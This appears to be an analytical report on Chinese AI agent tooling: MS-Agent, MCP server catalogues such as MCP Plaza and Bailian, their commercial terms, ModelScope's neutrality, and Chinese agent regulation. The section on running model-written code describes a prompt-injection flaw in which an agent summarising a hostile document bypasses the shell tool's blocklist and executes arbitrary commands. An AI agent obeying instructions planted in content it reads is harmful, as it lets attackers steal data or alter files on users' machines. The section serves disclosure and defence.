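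Users of such assistants accumulate files that are awkward to move. OpenClaw, for instance, keeps its memory in the agent's workspace, the folder of files it works from. Agent Hub, which ModelScope added to MS-Agent on 13 July 2026, copies workspaces to and from a repository on ModelScope. It can synchronise them in the background, keep backups and restore an earlier version. It also converts workspaces between seven frameworks, including OpenClaw, QwenPaw and MS-Agent, so users can take their files from one assistant to another. The converted agent may behave differently, because the new framework can have different tools or a different model.

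QwenPaw's developers advertise on PyPI that all data and tasks stay on the user's machine, with no third-party hosting. A user who uploads a workspace to Agent Hub to synchronise the assistant gives up part of that privacy, so it is worth checking what the workspace contains first.

### Running code that a model wrote

MS-Agent can run scripts from skills, code that a model has just written, and operating system commands. The documented protection for skills is a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files, which should keep damage from reaching the rest of the computer. By default, each run is limited to 2 GB of memory and five minutes. ModelScope's package *ms-enclave* creates and removes these containers.

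The container is on by default, but both quick-start examples in ModelScope's documentation and the sample configuration file turn it off. A developer who copies them will run the skills directly on the machine. In that mode, MS-Agent scans code for dangerous patterns, restricts file access and cleans up environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. ModelScope advises users to make sure they trust a skill's scripts before running them.

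Pattern matching is a weak defence because the same harmful command can be written in many ways, and a filter blocks only those its developers thought of. MS-Agent's shell tool, a separate component that runs operating-system commands, had this problem. On 2 March 2026, the US-based CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) reported that attackers could get past the tool's list of forbidden patterns without needing access to the computer. An agent asked to summarise a document could follow hostile instructions in the text and run any commands they contained, with all the permissions of the MS-Agent process. An attacker could then steal data, alter files or move on to other machines.

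OSV's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, rates the flaw as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. That seems low, because the rating assumes limited effects on the secrecy and integrity of data and none on availability, and someone who can run any command can usually do much worse. In November 2026, a forecasting model cited in GCVE's *CVE-2026-2256* put the chance of an attack using the flaw within 30 days at about 2%, higher than for roughly four in five known vulnerabilities.

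These records do not confirm a fix. The CERT Coordination Center notified ModelScope on 15 January but had obtained neither a patch nor a statement when it published its advisory. The records list versions up to 1.6.0rc1 as affected. This does not establish that 1.6.0 is safe, because 1.6.0rc1 was the newest version when the advisory appeared and the range may never have been extended. ModelScope's summary of changes in 1.6.0, released three weeks after the advisory, does not mention the flaw.

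Until ModelScope confirms a fix, it is safer to assume that later versions are also affected. The CERT Coordination Center recommends giving MS-Agent only content that the user trusts or has checked, and running agents that have the shell tool in a sandbox or with as few permissions as possible. It also suggests replacing the list of forbidden patterns with a strict list of permitted commands. The first recommendation is hard to follow with a research agent, which reads web pages written by strangers, so isolation matters most for research agents.

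## How agent tooling spread across Chinese platforms

By the end of May 2025, Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had all adopted MCP, and developers in China could choose among several catalogues of MCP servers. Alibaba ran two of them, of which MCP Plaza was more open to outside developers. The other belonged to Bailian, Alibaba Cloud's commercial platform for models and agents, which received most of Alibaba's later investment in paid agent services.

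### The catalogues of spring 2025

Bailian launched more than 50 MCP services on 9 April 2025, at about the same time as MCP Plaza opened. They included the mapping app Amap, the note-taking app Notion and Alibaba's cloud desktop, Wuying. Customers could combine them with any of over 200 models and leave the hosting to Alibaba. The company estimated that building an agent this way takes five minutes, according to Li Wenyao's report on the launch for Huanqiu.

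A week later, on 16 April, Ant Group opened an MCP section with more than 30 services in Tbox (百宝箱), its agent-building platform. According to Huanqiu, Ant promised that users could build an agent in three minutes. Tbox also carried Amap and Wuying, so adding the companies' counts together would overstate the number of different tools. Ant planned to add a security scheme covering agents' identities, permissions and users' privacy. The working group behind the scheme included the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute.

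At a conference on 25 April where Baidu was courting developers, its chairman, Robin Li, predicted a boom, telling them that building agents with MCP was "like building mobile apps in 2010". KrASIA's *As AI agents multiply, is MCP the protocol to watch?*, translated from the Chinese business site 36Kr, reports that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu had each launched an MCP platform.

ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, had a catalogue called MCP Servers by 20 May, according to GMT8Press' *Volcano Engine released MCP Servers, currently open-source* (2025). It worked with the division's model service and with Trae, ByteDance's coding tool. Tencent Cloud's catalogue has the same Chinese name as ModelScope's, MCP广场. One entry, Tencent Cloud's *MiniMax-MCP* (2025), dates from 22 May and offers a server that generates speech, images and video. Tencent hosted the server for free, but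 the server relied on the AI company MiniMax, which could charge for the generated media.

### Why Chinese companies adopted an American standard

The companies gave practical reasons. Xu Zhiyuan, a product expert at Bailian, predicted that agents would far outnumber existing software applications within a few years, and said Alibaba therefore needed a full range of MCP services. Chen Ziqian, an engineer at ModelScope, told 36Kr that developers had previously needed to understand both the model and every outside tool, and to work out which was at fault when something failed.

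These reasons for wanting a standard do not explain why Chinese companies chose Anthropic's, or why so many did so that April. KrASIA attributes the timing to other adopters. The coding tools Cursor, Visual Studio Code and Cline added MCP in February, OpenAI announced its support on 27 March, and Google followed in early April. Bailian's launch came 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, so Alibaba had presumably started work before it, but OpenAI's decision made the industry much less likely to split between rival standards.

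MCP was also unusually safe to adopt because it works with any model and a company can use it without buying anything from Anthropic. KrASIA contrasts it with OpenAI's GPT store, where developers' creations ran only inside OpenAI's product.

Adopting MCP also took little work, because a company could put a thin MCP server in front of an existing programming interface, but the results could be poor. KrASIA describes a developer, Tang Shuang, who examined a map provider's server with fewer than 20 tools. Five required geographic coordinates. The weather tool required an official region ID and came with no guidance on finding one, so users had to look it up through the provider's other services. The provider had adopted the standard while keeping control of the data that made it useful. That control was probably part of MCP's appeal to large companies, which could use a standard connection and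 still decide what to put behind it.

### Alibaba's paid services in 2026

On 3 June 2026, Alibaba opened its Qwen app, a consumer assistant, to other companies' agents and skills. Luckin Coffee, KFC, the drinks chain Mixue and China Eastern Airlines were among the first to test them. In an example from *Qwen opens platform to third-party AI Agents* (Wu, 2026), a user asks for a meal for two under 60 yuan from the nearest KFC, and the app finds and orders it. Unlike MCP Plaza, where developers find parts for their own agents, the Qwen app lets businesses reach consumers through Alibaba's assistant.

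One Key MCP followed on 5 August. Developers previously had to apply for credentials and set up a login for each service. Now a single Bailian key covers all the participating services, and Alibaba Cloud handles the billing. IT之家's *阿里云上线 One Key MCP 服务* (2026) reports that One Key MCP began with 14 partners in six fields. It works with Alibaba's own coding agent, Qoder, and with American ones such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Sharing a standard with American companies clearly benefits Chinese services commercially, because they can reach developers who never open an Alibaba application.

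By late September, One Key MCP offered more than 100 services, including Amap, the travel agency Fliggy and the wholesale marketplace 1688. The August figure counted partners, and one partner can supply several services, so the two figures can't be compared directly to measure growth. The September figure comes from Caijing's *阿里千问AI平台全面升级模型服务、Agent服务、AI应用* (2026), which reprints company publicity.

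Agent Studio, which Alibaba Cloud launched on Bailian on 14 August, runs agents for customers. Pandaily's *Alibaba Cloud's Ambition Is Not Agent Builder* (2026) describes it as taking over the "dirty work" of agent infrastructure. A company that builds an agent with MS-Agent has to keep the program running, store its memory and manage its keys. Agent Studio handles all three and also chooses a model for each task. Caijing reports that these functions have more than 50 separate programming interfaces, and that a simpler one is planned to set everything up in a single request.

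### MCP Plaza and Bailian compared

Both catalogues start hosted servers with the same *npx* and *uvx* commands. They differ mainly in their commercial arrangements.

| | MCP Plaza | Bailian |
|---|---|---|
| Who may list a tool publicly | Developers who submit a server | Alibaba and partner companies |
| Who runs it | ModelScope, the provider or the user | Alibaba Cloud or the provider |
| Who pays | Connecting involves no payment, but the service behind a tool may charge | The user, according to use, with some free quotas |
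| Who holds the keys | The user gets a key from each service that needs one | One Bailian key covers all One Key services |

Any Bailian customer can add a server, but Alibaba Cloud's *Introduction to MCP* states that only the customer who added a custom server can see it. A developer who wants other people to find a new tool is therefore better off with MCP Plaza.

Hosting a custom server on Bailian costs very little. In the basic mode, Alibaba Cloud charges 0.000156 yuan per second while the server is handling a call, and nothing while it is idle. A thousand calls of two seconds each would cost about 0.31 yuan. A faster mode keeps the server ready at all times for 0.000036 yuan per second, or about 93 yuan for 30 days, plus the charge for calls. At these prices, Alibaba Cloud seems to offer hosting mainly to sell models and computing power rather than to profit from the hosting itself.

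Customers can also turn Alibaba Cloud's own operations into MCP tools, including those that control rented servers. In 2023, Li and colleagues had to write a schema by hand before ModelScopeGPT could renew a server. Now, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Custom MCP Services*, the customer selects a ready-made service and assigns it a role with defined permissions. A narrow role is a safeguard because it limits what the agent can do, regardless of the model's output.

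Developers who pay for Bailian still face the risk of running a stranger's code. Alibaba Cloud tells customers to check a server's source code themselves, and its example configuration doesn't fix the package version, the same weakness as on MCP Plaza. Under Alibaba Cloud's terms, disputes over a third-party service are solely the third party's responsibility. A developer who loses money through a partner's faulty tool would have to pursue the partner, even though Alibaba issued both the key and the bill.

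### Five meanings of "open"

GMT8Press calls ByteDance's catalogue "open source" and then explains that companies can upload their own tools to it. Accepting outside tools is different from being open source, but announcements about agent tooling often conflate the two. Agent tooling can be open in at least five ways, and ModelScope and Bailian differ on most of them.

| What may be open | ModelScope | Bailian |
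|---|---|---|
| The protocol | Yes, MCP | Yes, MCP |
| The framework's code | Yes, MS-Agent | No, Agent Studio is a hosted service |
| The model weights | Yes for the models it distributes, though MS-Agent can also use closed ones | Only for some models |
| The right to list a tool | Yes, with an automated check for hosted servers | Only for Alibaba and its partners |
| The freedom to run a tool elsewhere | Often | Yes for a customer's own package, usually not for a partner's service |

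The protocol matters least in this comparison because everyone has adopted it. An open protocol lets a client connect to any server, but the server's owner can still refuse or charge for access.

The freedom to run a tool elsewhere is the hardest to judge. MiniMax's server, for example, is a public package that anyone can run on a laptop, on Tencent Cloud or on another host. But the package only passes requests to MiniMax, which generates the speech and video on its own machines and requires a MiniMax key. A user can therefore easily switch from Tencent to another host but still depends on MiniMax. Many tools in MCP Plaza have the same limit, including Alipay's payment server. A tool that does its work locally, such as a file converter, is much more portable because it doesn't depend on a provider's service.

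One Key MCP also makes developers dependent on Alibaba's key. A developer who builds an agent around ten One Key services and then leaves Bailian would need separate credentials from each provider, with up to ten new accounts and bills, assuming all ten sell directly. The agent's code might barely change, since the protocol is the same.

### Is ModelScope neutral?

Zhou Jingren, who started ModelScope, told Li Wenyao that it had been open, neutral and non-profit from the beginning. Alibaba's competitors publish there. In a July 2025 bulletin, ModelScope announced new models from Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu, and a chart-making MCP server from Ant. Google, Nvidia and ByteDance sent speakers to its first developer conference. These companies would have had less reason to take part if ModelScope had heavily favoured Alibaba's models.

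The other reading is that ModelScope brings developers to Alibaba's cloud. Developers must link an Alibaba Cloud account to use its hosted models, according to *ModelScope Provider Setup*, a guide from the independent chat application LobeChat. ModelScope allows 2,000 free calls a day. For anyone who needs more, Cherry Studio's *ModelScope* suggests paying for a service such as Bailian. A developer who started with the free calls would by then already have an Alibaba Cloud account.

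ModelScope may also require a linked Alibaba Cloud account to make it harder for people to open several accounts and get more free computing. Cherry Studio's guide even recommends switching to a backup account after reaching the daily limit. But this better explains why ModelScope checks identities than why it uses Alibaba to do so, since a neutral organisation could verify users without tying them to one company's cloud.

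Much of the evidence fits both readings. Alibaba Cloud earns money when customers run models on its machines, whichever company trained them, and Bailian sells access to Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek. Alibaba Cloud therefore benefits when ModelScope hosts competitors' models. The competitors can reach millions of developers through ModelScope without giving up other channels. Their presence is good evidence that ModelScope doesn't exclude rival models, but weak evidence about whether it is neutral between cloud providers.

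A better test would be whether developers can move a project from ModelScope to Tencent Cloud or Volcano Engine as easily as to Alibaba Cloud. MS-Agent partly passes because developers can replace its default models with another provider's. The hosted model service fails, at least at registration. The number of ModelScope users who later pay for Alibaba Cloud would show how well the hub works as a sales channel, though Alibaba could profit from the hub even if nobody had designed it as one.

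Both readings also leave out the role of Hangzhou, where Alibaba has its headquarters. EHangzhou's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026), published on the city government's website, presents ModelScope as part of Hangzhou's support for open-source AI. A ModelScope Developer Center opened there in November 2025 with shared workspaces and help for start-ups, and more than 60 developers moved in within weeks. The city government has its own reasons to want an active hub, whether or not the developers who use it buy Alibaba's services.

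ModelScope seems fairly neutral about whose models and tools it carries, but much less so about whose cloud they run on.

### Evidence of actual use

There is little independent evidence that people use these catalogues. The best comes from other software makers. Cherry Studio and Moonshot AI both built ways to import servers from MCP Plaza, and LobeChat wrote instructions for using ModelScope's models. These developers probably expected demand, but their work does not show how many of their users connected a server or kept using it.

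Tang Shuang's experience with the map server is also independent evidence, but it supports the opposite conclusion. It is a single case from 2025, and the provider may have improved the server since.

Company figures are more plentiful but less useful. Caijing reports that the number of customers for Alibaba Cloud's model platform grew sixfold in a year, but that count does not separate customers who only generate text from those whose agents call tools. ModelScope also encouraged activity with a prize fund of 500,000, presumably in yuan, for an MCP and agent contest in 2025, so contest entries are a poor guide to ordinary demand. In a report on the Qwen app, Wu questions how well the new agents will work in practice and whether consumers will want them.

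Alibaba Cloud could settle part of this. Bailian bills by use, so the company must already count calls to many of its tools.

### Chinese rules on agents and their tools

Chinese policy has promoted agents more than it has restricted them. In August 2025, the State Council, China's central government, issued its "AI+" opinions, which call for AI in almost every industry and stress open-source development. They set a target of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027.

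On 8 May 2026, three authorities, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued more specific opinions on agents, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports. The opinions, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. Users must keep the final say over what an agent does on its own. Ordering a meal through the Qwen app would presumably need authorisation, but the opinions do not assign particular actions to each group.

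Several items in the opinions are relevant to catalogues such as MCP Plaza. The authorities want tighter security for the extension tools agents use and a system for sharing supply-chain warnings. They also want platforms that distribute agents to set fair rules and define each side's responsibilities, and open-source communities to pay more attention to agents. They support creating agent software stores. Most of this is policy direction, phrased as things to encourage, guide or explore, and the opinions set no penalties or deadlines for catalogues. The authorities foresee registration, testing and recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, but leave everyday office and entertainment uses mainly to self-assessment and platform rules.

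China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is less satisfied with MCP than the companies were in 2025. MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) argues that international protocols such as MCP do not fully meet the industry's needs. In June 2026, China published its first national standard for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, which the ministry had developed with more than 70 companies. The standard gives each agent a unique identity code and requires agents to verify each other before they interact. Its seventh part covers how agents call outside tools, which MCP also covers.

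The Z in the standard's name marks it as guidance, and *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) also calls it a guideline, so ModelScope can keep using MCP. If government buyers started to require the new standard, the Plaza might have to support a second format or translate between the two. Geopolitechs warns that incompatible Chinese and American systems could fragment the market, but also notes that Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation body working on agent standards, so Chinese companies are taking part in both efforts.

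The one clearly binding set of rules on a type of agent is a set of interim measures, in force since 15 July 2026, for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Providers must remind users that they are talking to an AI and must not aim to make them dependent. According to HKCNA's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), work assistants, customer service and similar tools fall outside the measures unless they involve such interaction. An ordinary MCP server for maps or payments would not be covered, though a companion agent that used the server might be.

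Alibaba and ByteDance shut down the custom agents in their Qwen and Doubao apps on the day the measures took effect. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) links the decision to the new rules. ByteDance cited a "product adjustment", and an analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought weak commercial prospects had also played a part. Qwen users lost their personal agents six weeks after the app had opened to agents from KFC and China Eastern.

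Other commitments are voluntary. In July 2026, internet companies including Baidu signed a pact on agents and personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). In November, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and others joined a wider convention led by CAICT. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight areas, which include trust, security and compatibility between platforms. Alibaba has therefore promised to improve the security of agents, but the convention is not legally binding.

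None of these measures requires ModelScope to inspect an MCP server before listing it, though China's general laws on cybersecurity and personal data apply to the hub. A stricter duty would most likely come from the item on extension tools in the May opinions. If regulators made that item binding, ModelScope's check that a hosted server can start would probably not be enough.
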